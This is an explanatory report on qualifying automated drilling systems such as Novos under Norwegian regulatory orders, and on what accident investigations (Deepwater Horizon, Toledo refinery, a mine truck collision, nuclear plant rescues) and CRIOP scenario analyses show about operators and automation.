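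As a second safeguard, the plan called for an evaluation after the first three mobile rigs had used Novos in 2019 and before the system went to every rig drilling for Equinor. Nobody carried it out. If a display fault affected one crew in three, an evaluation on three rigs would have had about a 70% chance of finding it (1 − (2/3)³), while the factory test had almost no chance.

Individual rigs had made risk assessments, but Equinor did not use their experience in the qualification or follow up DNV's findings there. It could not explain when or how it had made the risk assessment for the "ready for first use" step. When asked for criteria that covered operations or human factors, it could point only to user participation, which in other projects had sometimes meant a single workshop. At least eight facilities had adopted the system by the time of the 2022 inspection.

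### The orders of 2022 and 2025

In June 2022, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Order after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) required Equinor to correct this. Equinor had until 1 May 2023 to draw up criteria and demonstrate through qualification that Novos could meet the requirements. It also had to introduce compensatory measures by 1 October 2022 to keep drilling with Novos safe in the meantime.

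The regulator let rigs keep using Novos. This is defensible, because removing it from a working rig would be another large change for the crew, and the inspectors had not linked Novos to an accident. But the order did not expressly forbid Equinor from installing it on more rigs.

Havtil (2025) lists three meetings about the order in 2023, the last in December. Havtil also asked Equinor several times to clarify the criteria and explain how they represented real use. It then learned through other work that Equinor had installed Novos on several mobile rigs or planned to do so, and called the company to a meeting on 12 September 2025. Equinor said at the meeting that it had chosen to keep Novos at readiness level 4. The qualification had therefore not advanced since the 2022 inspection, and the deadline had passed more than two years earlier.

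Equinor deserves some credit for not claiming a higher level than it could support, but its position is hard to make consistent. If the factory test in 2019 had completed first use, Novos should have moved beyond "ready for first use". If it had not, the plan gave no basis for using the system on several rigs. The years of drilling after the test could have supplied the missing evidence, but only if somebody had collected it and judged it against criteria.

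The new order of 19 December 2025 closed the gap in the old one by requiring qualification before any other facility starts using Novos. Its deadline is 1 June 2026. It does not require the rigs that already had Novos to stop using it. Havtil (2025) gave Equinor three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy.

Havtil asked Equinor to give notice when it had complied. Havtil's page on the order records no such notice and no appeal, so it is unclear whether Equinor met the deadline. The public account also does not include Equinor's reasons for keeping Novos at level 4, because Havtil reports the company's statement without them. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) covers the order and how Equinor says it benefits from artificial intelligence, but includes no comment from the company on Novos.

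After the inspection of Enabler, Equinor told the regulator that it had taken measures to follow up the findings with all the rig owners it hired. Those measures were still being introduced when the inspectors visited Askepott, so the inspectors did not examine them. Teigen told a conference in June 2024 that the regulator's follow-up covered every facility working for Equinor. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Human and organisational factors* also describes companies carrying out extensive measures after the regulator's inspections. These responses do not provide the demonstration that the two orders required.

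Established methods of qualifying technology may be part of the difficulty. Teigen acknowledged that new and complex technologies challenge them. Unlike a valve, software keeps changing after its tests as the supplier updates it, so the assumptions behind its qualification need repeated checking. This is a fair reason for the work to be slow, but it does not explain why nobody evaluated Novos on the first three rigs, since that evaluation required no new method.

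### Operational risk on Transocean Enabler

Enabler used other automated drilling products. The division of responsibility that Equinor described to the inspectors at the first meeting appeared complete. The supplier developed the technology and worked with a classification society to test it and assess its internal risk, meaning the risk that the software itself fails. Transocean, as the user, assessed the risks of changing to the new system and operating it. Work procedures would then address those risks.

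The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that Equinor had never checked whether this happened and had no plan to. Transocean could produce two general hazard reports, from 2017 and 2021, and a risk register from 2018. These documents contained little about people or organisation. No analysis covered the operational risk of introducing the systems on this rig, which Equinor would have discovered if it had asked to see one.

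The drilling contractor is well placed to manage operational risk because it knows its rig and crew better than the oil company does. But Equinor had required the technology in the contract and set targets for its use. Some of the risk came from those decisions, which Transocean could not change alone. Equinor therefore had to follow up what it delegated, as the regulations also require.

The division between internal and operational risk also caused problems when the software changed. Enabler received about 300 updates, corrections and improvements between the installation of ADC and the inspection. Counting from December 2017, when one of the systems was being tested on the rig, that is about one every five days. The companies mainly assessed the internal risk of each update, meaning the risk that the change itself might go wrong. For a number of the changes, inspectors could not establish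 from the documents or staff how the effects on operations had been handled, either individually or in combination.

An update can work as its programmers intended and still cause a driller to make a mistake, for instance if it moves a button or changes when the system hands back control. If only one change in a hundred had such an effect, the crew would have met three. Several individually harmless changes can also add up to a system that no longer behaves as the crew learned to expect. The inspectors recorded the weak assessment of updates as an improvement point, not a non-conformity.

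The crew disagreed about who was responsible for eTally, the digital record of pipe length, despite considerable preparation for its introduction. The inspectors' list of documents includes a plan for the first use of eTally, a usability report from a pilot and a hazard report that covers it. But the rig's local procedure for ADC, which could have assigned responsibility for the record, described neither eTally nor the early kick detection system.

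### Targets measured in minutes and seconds

Under the Enabler contract, Equinor measured Transocean partly on speed and on efficient use of the automated systems. The inspectors saw 28 "micro-KPIs", which were performance targets, in minutes and seconds, for individual operations and parts of operations. The results were reviewed at daily meetings on the rig. The crew and their supervisors told the inspectors that the number of targets, their level and the way they were reported created excessive time pressure, which affected safe working. On Askepott, some measurements went to two decimal places, and managers differed in how well they understood that publicising them could add to the pressure.

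Measuring crews against a timed target captures the cost of caution but not its benefit. Suppose a driller pauses for 15 minutes to investigate an odd reading. At a day rate of 400,000 dollars, the pause costs about 4,170 dollars in rig hire. If a lost section of well costs 5 million dollars, pausing is worthwhile if at least one pause in 1,200 prevents such a loss. People at the daily meeting would see 1,200 delays but not the loss that was avoided, and probably nobody would know which pause had prevented it.

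A contractor's targets for using automation and for drilling fast also conflict when the automation is slower than the driller. This conflict was one reason for the frequent mode changes on Askepott.

The evidence that the targets caused harm is limited. The inspectors heard about the pressure from people who worked under it, but they did not connect any specific target with a specific error. Their criticism that Equinor had not adequately assessed how its targets affected safe working was narrower and easier to establish.

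### The joint audit of 2013

Both the targets and the gaps between companies predate automated drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the offshore regulators of north-west Europe audited how companies handled the human side of well control. Rob Miles of the British regulator drew up the plan. His paper *Post Deepwater Horizon* (Miles, 2012) divided the subject into four "control loops": the control panel, the people, the organisation and the interface between companies. For the interface, the auditors were to ask who does what in an emergency, whether the companies had tested those arrangements together, and whether deadlines or penalty clauses could influence the crew.

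The North Sea Offshore Authorities Forum's *Human and Organisational Factors in Well Control* (2013) reports on eleven audits by regulators from five countries. Displays and controls were generally good. On every rig, people gave strong assurances that the driller could close the well without asking anyone. The interfaces between companies raised the most concern.

The oil company and the drilling contractor each have a safety management system, and a "bridging document" is supposed to settle which rules apply on the rig. All the companies had such documents, but the quality varied, and often nobody had systematically compared the two systems to find conflicts. In one audit, no bridging document covered well control. In another case, the driller was clear that closing the well was his decision, but the bridging document made it a joint decision between the contractor's rig manager and the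 oil company. A driller who followed the document would have to find two other people before closing the well, rather than closing it at once as the poster in the cabin instructs.

Follow-up was also weak. One bridging document required the oil company to audit its contractors' safety management regularly, but staff onshore could name only one audit since April 2011. The auditors saw many targets for drilling progress, often with penalties for lost time, but none specifically for well control. Such targets are possible, since some companies timed crews' reactions in unannounced drills, in which they diverted the mud flow or changed another reading. Managers also praised drillers for closing the well early.

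Eleven audits are a small sample, although the regulators considered it reasonably representative. The regulators relied on interviews and documents, as the later Norwegian inspectors did, and did not count how often a poor interface had delayed a decision. The audits are still a useful partial baseline because they show that unclear interfaces, unverified contractors and one-sided targets were common before ADC. Automation did not create these weaknesses, so the findings from the inspections of Enabler and Askepott should not be attributed entirely to it.

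ADC makes the division of responsibility between companies more important. Software keeps changing after delivery, and its makers have knowledge that the contractor may not be able to get. Many companies are also involved. Under the 2026 agreements that Equinor announced, 15 firms, including Sekal, have separate contracts for specialist services. SLB is to share delivery of its services on five of the 15 installations where it works.

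### Vår Energi and the case for proven systems

In December 2025 Havtil inspected another Norwegian oil company, Vår Energi, which was introducing Novos together with Sekal's program Drilltronics. The inspectors interviewed three senior people, so their findings cover the company's decisions, not how drillers fared with the systems. Vår Energi regarded both products as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. According to Havtil, the company based this view on the suppliers' own assessments and on positive experience elsewhere, and concluded that the products needed no qualification.

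Three months earlier, Equinor had told the same regulator that Novos was still only "ready for first use". The two companies may have meant different versions or uses. But if the industry's positive experience included Equinor's rigs, Vår Energi was relying on experience that Equinor had not used to complete a qualification.

Vår Energi did recognise that three other products needed qualifying, including pipe with a built-in data cable. It had no process for this, so it used its ordinary procedure for approving changes, which did not provide for qualification criteria. The company said it followed DNV's recommended practice for technology qualification, but the acceptance criteria it showed the inspectors were general goals, not the specific ones the practice describes. It also could not explain how it would qualify the products together, apart from testing that the installed system worked.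 It had realised in 2025 that it needed a qualification process, but had not started to create one.

Havtil (2026) classed the non-conformities as serious breaches and issued an order on 5 February 2026. Vår Energi had two weeks to present a binding plan, and it had to draw up criteria and complete qualification before using the systems. Havtil had discussed the difficulties of qualifying automated drilling systems with the company in 2024, and its warnings also covered known products used in a new way.

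The industry has a serious case for reusing proven systems. Repeating every test on every rig would cost money and delay any safety benefit. Long use on many rigs can reveal rare faults that no factory test would find. Crews that move between rigs with the same system have less to relearn, and a correction made for one rig can help all of them. Rune Nedregaard, who is in charge of wells at Equinor, said in May 2026 that the company was moving towards industry standards to simplify work, reduce costs and increase pace "while maintaining safety". This was a general argument and not about Novos.

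How much a good record proves depends on how people keep it. Suppose a system has made *n* pipe connections without a reported dangerous failure, and crews report a share *r* of the failures that occur. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate per connection is then no higher than about

3 / (*n* × *r*)

For 3,000 connections, or about 30 wells of 3,000 metres, the limit is one failure in 1,000 if crews report every failure, and one in 100 if they report only one failure in ten. If an update after the first 27 wells changed the function, only the last 300 connections count as evidence. At the lower reporting rate, the limit then rises to one in ten, though the actual failure rate may be much lower.

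By this measure, Novos had a weaker record than its years of use suggest, because the supplier had kept changing the system and nobody had collected the rigs' experience for the qualification. Experience from one rig may also provide little evidence of how Novos will perform on another rig, where it runs alongside a different control system.

Relying on the supplier's assessment also removes an independent check. If three companies each have a 30% chance of missing a fault and examine the system separately, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases. If two of them accept the third's conclusion, the chance is 30%, even though all three have approved the system. The auditors in 2013 found the same problem with measurements on a rig. Data about the well was displayed in several offices, which could look like independent confirmation, but it sometimes came from a single source.

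A sensible rule would let a company reuse the tests that still apply and examine only what is new, such as a different control system, a changed function or a crew that has never worked with automation. Vår Energi had made no assessment of its own for either Novos or Drilltronics, but it could have built on existing work. The documents that the inspectors used include risk assessments of Novos on two rigs, COSL Pioneer and COSL Prospector, and a human factors assessment of Pioneer by DNV.

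## Accident investigations and failures that operators corrected

Accident investigators work back from harm to its causes, unlike inspectors, who look for weaknesses before they cause harm. Investigation reports can therefore connect a confusing display or a missing procedure to what happened next. Investigations of a blowout, a mine collision and a refinery fire describe what the machines did and what people knew at the time. Far fewer documents describe cases in which automation failed and an operator corrected the failure.

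### A pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was the oil company and Transocean the drilling contractor. The crew first had to check that the cement at the bottom of the well would keep oil and gas out after the rig had gone. They did this with a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches for signs that fluid is coming in. In the earlier example of a 3,000-metre well with fluids at 438 bar, a full column of seawater (1.03 kg/l) would press back with only 303 bar, and the cement would have to hold the other 135 bar.

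The crew tested the well twice and by about 8 p.m. had wrongly concluded that it was stable. At around 9.50 p.m. mud and gas shot up onto the rig. The gas exploded, and eleven people died.

In *Everything was fine*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015) tried to explain why the crew had misread the test. The title comes from the senior toolpusher's testimony about a telephone call at 9.20 p.m., half an hour before the blowout. The researchers compared ten sources, mostly investigation reports, with a model of drillers' situation awareness. They found problems particularly in how the crew interpreted the state of the well.

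The crew had several reasons to expect a good result. A different pressure test had gone well that morning. The meeting before the job covered the general procedure but not what to do if the test failed. The crew also seem to have treated the previous day's difficulties with the cement job as a separate matter. They had pumped 424 barrels of an unusually heavy fluid into the well, and probably had little experience handling so much of it. The job was six weeks behind schedule, and one toolpusher was already due to be promoted on his next assignment.

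Much of this work was manual, and Roberts and colleagues point out that the test requires a more active role from the crew than everyday monitoring does. Automation had not put the crew out of the loop, because they were operating equipment and gathering readings to make their own decision. They drew the wrong conclusion from the information they had. Deepwater Horizon is therefore good evidence that trouble can arise in unusual situations without automation, but weak evidence that automation makes people less ready.

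The account of the crew's thinking is partly guesswork, because key people died and the researchers had to infer their reasoning from survivors and later reports. The test of the model was also easy to pass, since its components only had to appear in the sources, and most accident reports mention expectation or experience somewhere. Two coders agreed fairly well when coding the first pressure test, but one had trained the other and coded the remaining hours alone.

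The Deepwater Horizon crew might have been more suspicious if they had known of an earlier near miss. According to OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, the UK authorities kept the report on it confidential, and Transocean's notes never reached the rig. The US presidential commission on the accident thought events "may have unfolded very differently" if the crew had learned the lessons of the near miss.

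### The "inhibited" gas alarm

Automation played a larger part in events after the gas reached the rig. The National Academies describe a computer network that let the bridge team monitor drilling, power, position, and fire and gas detection.

PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reported testimony from Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, that the alarm had been set to "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) supports a narrower claim, that certain detectors were inhibited but still reported gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, a commentary on the maritime news site gCaptain, explains that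 inhibiting a detector stops it from setting off the general alarm for everyone on board.

Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, so "disabled" is too strong a word for the whole system. However, some detectors were bypassed or inoperable.

The response to the alarms probably mattered more. Gas that enters an engine room can ignite there, but the detectors did not automatically shut down the engines or stop the flow of outside air. The bridge crew had to do this, but Transocean had given them no training or procedure for deciding when, and nobody did it. The second explosion, in or beside an engine room, cut all electrical power. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in that area.

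More automation might have helped on Deepwater Horizon, because designers could foresee gas in an air intake and the response had to be quick. But the rig used engine power to hold its position above the well, so a false alarm that stopped the engines could have set it adrift while it was still connected. Designers have to weigh that risk against the chance that people will hesitate when the alarm is real.

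The crew also struggled to tell whether their emergency equipment had worked. When the subsea supervisor tried to disconnect the rig from the well, the panel's indications looked right, but he concluded that the signal had never left the panel.

### A road that existed only in the software

In 2014 an autonomous haul truck collided with a manned water cart at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, describes the sequence in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. During a night shift, a control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted the intersection on the ground.

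The water cart was coming from the opposite direction. Its driver did not know the truck was going to turn, and tried to swerve when they realised it was. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart in its path but could not avoid it. The cart's driver received minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

By a rough calculation, the truck would have had to start responding when the vehicles were about 115 metres apart to stop in time if the cart did not slow down. This assumes that both were travelling at 40 km/h, and that the truck took one second to start braking and then lost 2 m/s of speed every second. The truck would have needed about 42 metres and 6.6 seconds to stop, and the cart would have covered another 73 metres in that time. A truck that reacts only to obstacles on its assigned route may get much less warning, because an oncoming vehicle is not on that route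 until the two paths cross.

The cart had a screen showing the truck's planned path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path when the two vehicles collided. The screen helps only when the driver looks at it, and a driver in a mine at night also has to watch the road. WorkSafe WA lists the unmarked intersection among the direct causes and the driver's incomplete awareness as a contributory cause. It also criticises how the mine managed changes to roads in the control system.

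Skraaning and Jamieson's term "systemic failure" fits this collision better than Bainbridge's argument about fading skill. The truck followed its instructions, but the software's map did not match what people could see on the ground. The driver was not supervising the truck or waiting to take over from it, and a turn towards an excavator is ordinary work in a mine, so fading skill does not explain the collision.

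People can also be in danger after an autonomous vehicle has stopped for safety. In a near miss described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two haul trucks stopped as designed. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. As the operators tried to climb aboard, the trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

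### Twelve hours of alarms at the Toledo refinery

On 20 September 2022, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey died in a fire at the refinery BP ran near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the day from control system records, radio traffic and interviews. Its *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the fire to a small disturbance the evening before, when water began to collect in the wrong part of the plant.

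By the next morning, the disturbance had raised the pressure downstream. Relief valves opened, a pipe shook until a drain line broke off, and naphtha, a light flammable liquid, leaked out. Staff shut down one unit and bypassed another, the coker gas plant. The main crude oil tower kept running but was unstable all day. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting it down or circulating oil through it without new feed, but decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the night shift did not learn that anyone had considered these options.

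The table follows the night shift. Board operators work at the control room consoles, and outside operators work among the equipment.

| Time | What happened | What people did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 4.56 p.m. | A board operator began removing light crude oil from the feed, and a pump automatically added heavy crude to keep the total constant | How strongly the tower would react about 40 minutes later |
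| 5.41 p.m. | With a drum of naphtha filling fast, a board operator opened a valve to send the excess to the bypassed gas plant | The day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the receiving tower |
| 6.09 p.m. | The receiving tower overflowed into the fuel gas drum, which normally held gas for the furnaces and boilers | Where the liquid was coming from |
| 6.17 p.m. | Outside operators began to drain the drum | The liquid was naphtha; they thought it was a water-based solution |
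| 6.39 p.m. | The brothers were releasing liquid straight onto the ground | The control room did not know they were doing this |
| 6.46 p.m. | The vapour ignited, probably at a furnace | |
| 7.04 p.m. | A board operator identified the source and closed the valve | |

The instruments made the problem harder to understand. One level gauge calculated the liquid's height from its pressure, assuming the liquid was about as dense as water. Naphtha has about 72% of that density, so the gauge would read about 72% when naphtha filled its whole range. It stopped at 67% and never reached its highest alarm, although two other instruments indicated that the drum was full. When the outside operators opened a small valve at the gauge, the reading fell to zero, as if they had emptied the drum. A nearby gas detector sounded only locally, because somebody had inadvertently disabled its alarm in the control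 room.

Between 6.50 a.m. and 6.49 p.m., the console recorded 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds. That period ends three minutes after the fire began, so the count may include alarms from after the release. From 5.30 to 6.45 p.m. the console recorded 765 alarms, one every six seconds. Industry guidance treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6.10 p.m. A board operator radioed the outside operators about seven minutes later, and the console received 55 alarms in between.

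Six alarms produced almost half of the 765 soundings, and settings that delay or combine repeated alarms would have reduced the total. The operators could also hide an alarm temporarily, and one of them hid both high-level alarms on the tower that was about to overflow.

The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by overwhelming the operators. This is plausible, and one operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed". But the disturbance that set off the alarms also made the plant hard to control, and the two effects are hard to separate because no other crew faced the same disturbance with fewer alarms. Even with fewer alarms, the night shift would still not have learned from the console about the closed outlet or the managers' meeting.

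The finding about missing protection is stronger, because an automatic shut-off triggered by a high liquid level would have stopped the naphtha regardless of what the operators noticed. BP's guidance listed this kind of protection, but for this overflow the refinery relied on alarms, an operator's response and relief valves designed to protect against excess pressure. The furnaces' automatic safety systems could act only after liquid had entered the fuel pipes.

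Naphtha had also overflowed by the same route in 2019, and the refinery's hazard studies had identified a similar scenario. The event surprised the night shift, but the company had enough information to expect it. One of the two board operators had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the unit had no simulator. These facts suggest that an operator had never had the chance to gain the experience, and there is no sign that automation had eroded existing skills.

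Afterwards the CSB criticised the usual way of measuring alarm performance. A common target allows an alarm system to be in flood for 1% of a month, or about seven hours, so a month with one very bad shift can still meet it. The refinery's new owner has since started to analyse alarm floods daily as well as monthly, according to a later CSB summary.

### Three rescues in nuclear power

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned a study of occasions when people had rescued a situation that automation could not handle or had got wrong (Lackman, 2011, *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*). Lackman searched the authority's publications and asked people who worked with training and operating experience in the nuclear industry for good examples. He found three cases, one from training material, one from a colleague's memory, and one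 that is among the most thoroughly investigated events in Swedish nuclear power.

The well-documented case is the 2006 failure at Forsmark 1, a Swedish nuclear reactor. On 25 July, a short circuit in the switchyard outside sent a voltage surge through the plant's electrical systems. The reactor began to shut down automatically, as intended. But the surge had disabled part of the battery-backed power supply, and two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to connect. Many instruments lost power, and the operators could not see whether the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, had gone in.

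The operators made other checks by hand, following routines they had practised in a simulator. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators manually. The instruments came back, the operators confirmed the position of the rods, and the reactor was stable 45 minutes after the disturbance began.

The fuel had enough cooling throughout, so no meltdown was under way when the operators stepped in. A later analysis by the company and the regulator found that a meltdown would have been very likely if all four parts of the power system had failed and nobody had acted for eight hours. The surge had disabled several supposedly independent systems at once, which made that scenario easier to imagine.

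On 19 October 1989, a turbine at the Spanish reactor Vandellòs 1 lost 37 blades. The vibration tore open oil pipes and damaged a generator, and the escaping oil and hydrogen caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically but still needed cooling. The fire melted the pipes carrying the compressed air that moved most of the valves, and destroyed cables, lighting and the internal communication system. Seawater from a damaged cooling line poured through doors that should have been shut.

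Each air-driven valve also had a handwheel. Four main blowers circulated gas through the reactor to cool it. The crew concentrated on keeping two of them running and repeatedly had to adjust the water supply by hand. The flood stopped about 10 centimetres below the electrical connections of the last two pumps that the blowers depended on. The temperature came within 5 °C of the point at which the reactor could have lost its cooling completely. Workers drained the station overnight and restored the normal heat-removal system the next day.

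The crew at Vandellòs made up for weaknesses that the plant's owner already knew about. After the Chernobyl accident, the regulator had required improvements to the fire protection, electrical system and cooling, but the owner had not made them. The crew said later that they would have liked more staff at the start, better communications, stronger lamps and fewer people in the control room.

The remaining case, from Switzerland in 1996, is the clearest example of an automatic sequence operating in a situation its designers had not considered. A grid fault had disconnected a plant with two reactors. One reactor kept producing power for the plant, while the other shut down and drew electricity from the first through a single switch. The managers decided to use an automatic sequence to restart a turbine on the second reactor. For safety, one step of the sequence commands that switch to open,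 although it is normally open already. This time the switch was closed, and opening it would have cut off nearly all of the second reactor's electricity supply.

An operator who was not taking part in the restart realised this and told the supervisor. They stopped the sequence and connected the turbine by hand. He prevented another serious disturbance, but probably not a disaster, because the backup generators would probably have stabilised the reactor without him. Eberhard Wyrsch wrote the account from memory, with no official description of the event to work from, and the plant's own analysis did not record the moment when the operator spoke up.

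### What made recovery possible

In all three plants, when the automation could not act, people could turn a valve by hand, connect a generator or stop a sequence. They also had time to do so. International guidance for nuclear plants requires automatic systems to handle foreseen events for about the first 30 minutes, so that operators can think before they act. At Forsmark the operators had to step in sooner, but two generators were still working and the core was being cooled.

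At Toledo, nearly an hour passed between the opening of the valve and the release onto the ground. The board operators could have closed the valve from the console, but they did not know that it was the source of the problem. The crew at Forsmark also lacked information, but they knew what was missing and had practised other ways to get it.

Someone who is not busy with the operation may see what the others have missed. Lackman thinks the Swiss operator found it easier to question the plan because he was watching from outside it. The newcomer who helped at Three Mile Island was in a similar position. A company that cuts its crew to the number needed for routine operation may lose this check without noticing.

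Lackman recommends that people always be able to intervene when automation fails, but accepts that some safety functions are best protected from intervention. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, plant designers tended to limit operators' ability to stop automatic safety systems, because a mistaken intervention could lead to a situation nobody had planned for.

Whether operators should be able to override an automatic safety function depends on how reliable the function and the operators are. Suppose the function acts wrongly once in 1,000 demands, and operators who can stop it do so in 1% of the cases where it is right. Over 1,000 demands, they would prevent at most one wrong action and block about ten correct ones. An override makes sense if the function often faces conditions it was not designed for, or if a mistaken stop does little harm.

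### What "human error" and hindsight leave out

The CSB gives the cause of the Toledo fire as operators opening valves and removing a flange to release naphtha onto the ground. It lists the missing safeguards, the alarms and the failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing factors. Most of the full report covers those factors, and its first recommendation is for engineered protection against overfilling. But in a database that allows only one cause per accident, the fire would probably be classed as human error, and a reader might then recommend more training.

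Finer categories have the same weakness. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research in which 67% of drilling workers' situation awareness errors were failures to perceive information, mostly because the workers had not monitored or observed it. The percentage does not distinguish between a driller who stopped looking, one who had too many screens to watch, and one whose display made the reading hard to find. A better display would help the last driller much more than a reminder to pay attention would.

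Hindsight makes these judgements harsher. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the alarm that sounded most often at Toledo was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It was one of 203 different alarms at the time, but to someone who knows the outcome it looks like the answer to the operators' question. Roberts and colleagues follow the safety researcher Sidney Dekker in asking why an action seemed right to the people who took it. Sending naphtha to the gas plant seemed reasonable to the board operators because they wanted to avoid flooding a compressor and thought they had found spare storage.

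### Accidents and rescues without a total

Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, argue that incident records give too negative a picture of operators. Investigators study events that ended badly, and if an operator corrects a fault early, there is usually no incident to report. Lackman and Söderlund heard many stories of such corrections from experienced people but found hardly any in writing. They suspect that operators contribute more to safety than accident reports show.

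The three rescues were found by looking for successes, so the collection has the opposite bias to accident investigations. A case in which an operator tried to stop the automation and made things worse would not have qualified. The three cases show that operators can save a situation, but not how often they succeed.

Suppose that two plants each have one accident and nine dramatic rescues on record. Operators at the first plant also corrected 990 automation failures so early that nobody recorded them, while the second plant had no other failures. Operators mishandled one failure in 1,000 at the first plant and one in ten at the second, but the published records don't show this difference. Without records of the early corrections, it is also hard to tell a selection effect from a loss of readiness.

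Accident investigations and records of failures that operators corrected do not include the hours in which nothing went wrong. Companies sometimes publish how much their systems have operated without the number of incidents. CIO's *Fortescue driverless truck involved in low speed crash* reports that the mining company Fortescue's autonomous trucks had "safely travelled" more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, but gives no count of incidents over that distance. A fair comparison would need that count and the same figures for manned trucks doing similar work.

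In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues cite a study of large drones in the United States that found 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one per 100,000 for aircraft with a pilot on board. The leading causes involved poor attention to human factors, such as badly designed ground controls. Moving the pilot to the ground does not explain all of the difference, since drone technology was also less mature.

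Dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the thrusters that hold a vessel in place, would be a useful comparison for drilling because many rigs and ships depend on it. Hoem and colleagues describe a test in Norway in which the system dropped out on a small version of a planned autonomous ferry, which then ran into the harbour. When they wrote, nobody was systematically collecting data on failures in trials of autonomous ships, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it. These trials therefore cannot show how often operators regain control or which causes of failure are most common.

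Lackman and Söderlund suggest observing ordinary work, as a survey method in aviation does. Observers would record each time an operator corrected the automation, including the small corrections that never become incidents. If operators make one such correction every 50 hours, an observer needs about 5,000 hours to see a hundred, and may still not see one that goes wrong.

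## Scenario analyses and design reviews

A company can learn something about how people will cope with a new system before anyone uses it. Specialists can check the design against known requirements and take experienced operators through a possible accident on paper. Researchers can also study what earlier projects did. These methods cost little compared with an accident or a late redesign, but a paper analysis reveals only the problems that its participants think of.

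### How a CRIOP analysis works

CRIOP, short for Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis, is the Norwegian method that NOV applied to the Novos display. It began in 1990 as a way to review offshore control rooms, and companies now also use it for drillers' cabins and ship bridges. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. The workshop takes two to five days, and the whole analysis takes 10 to 30 working days.

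They recommend an analysis during conceptual design, another during detailed design and a third after a year of operation. In their rough illustration, a change that costs 10 to 100 dollars in the analysis phase costs 10,000 to 100,000 dollars once the control room is running.

A facilitator who knows human factors, preferably a neutral outsider, leads the group. The other members include two or three operators, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and a human factors specialist. The operators should have different backgrounds, because three who have always worked together may do little better than one at finding weaknesses. If each operator has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular weakness, three who think independently have a 66% chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.7³).

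The group starts with checklists in seven areas: general questions, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures, and training. The questions are yes-or-no, such as whether operators can reach the communication equipment from where they work. A shortlist of ten covers several things that inspectors found missing on Askepott or Enabler, including task analysis and clear responsibilities. Checklists are a quick way to find known faults, but a "yes" can be misleading, as the claim of user involvement was in Sætren's study.

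The group then chooses a scenario in which several safeguards fail and the operators come under stress. They draw it on a large sheet of paper, with a row for each person or machine that acts and time running from left to right. Arrows show which event led to which. For each event that involves an operator, the group works through questions about what the operator perceives, understands and expects to happen next:

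- What information reaches the operator, and could another source contradict it?
- How could the operator misinterpret it?
- Which decisions are possible, including wrong ones?
- Does the operator have the means and the time to act, and what happens if the action comes late or in the wrong order?

Participants ask how a different action at each point could have caused harm. Finally, they trace each weak point to its causes, list existing and missing safeguards, vote on priorities and assign each measure to a named person.

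### A valve that sticks during a connection

This invented scenario uses the well from the opening section, where the fluids in the rock are at 438 bar and the rock fractures at 453 bar. The lighter mud exerts 447 bar with the pumps running and 427 bar at rest, so the pressure-control valve has to hold 20 bar at the surface whenever the pumps stop. Here, the valve sticks and holds only 8 bar.

| Event | What the driller can see | What the driller has to decide | What the driller can do |
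|---|---|---|---|
| The driller starts an automatic connection, and the pumps slow down | Pump rate on the main screen, valve position on a side screen | Whether the valve is following the pumps | Stop the sequence while the pumps are still running |
| The valve sticks, and the pressure at the bottom falls to 435 bar | A pressure alarm, among others that every connection sets off | Whether this alarm is one of the usual ones | Call the pressure-control operator |
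| Fluid enters the well | Mud still returning after the pumps have stopped | Whether this is a kick or mud draining back | Prepare to close the blowout preventer |
| The sequence stops and hands over control | A message that gives no reason | Whether to restart the pumps or close the well | Either, but the pumps only if the pipe is still connected |

At the last event, many drillers would want to reverse their last action by bringing the pumps back to full rate. That would restore 20 bar of friction while the stuck valve still holds at least 8 bar. The pressure would reach 455 bar or more, and the rock would fracture. A slower restart might be safe, but the driller would have to know about the valve to choose it.

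The group would probably record four weak points: the pump rate and valve position are on different screens, the alarm resembles harmless ones, the message gives no reason, and nobody has settled whether the driller or the pressure-control operator decides on a restart. To choose remedies, Johnsen and colleagues use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures by how well they should work. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by substituting something safer, adding technical safeguards, improving procedures and training, and providing protective equipment. A technical safeguard that keeps the pumps running unless the valve responds would prevent this kick, whereas training would only make the driller more likely to notice it.

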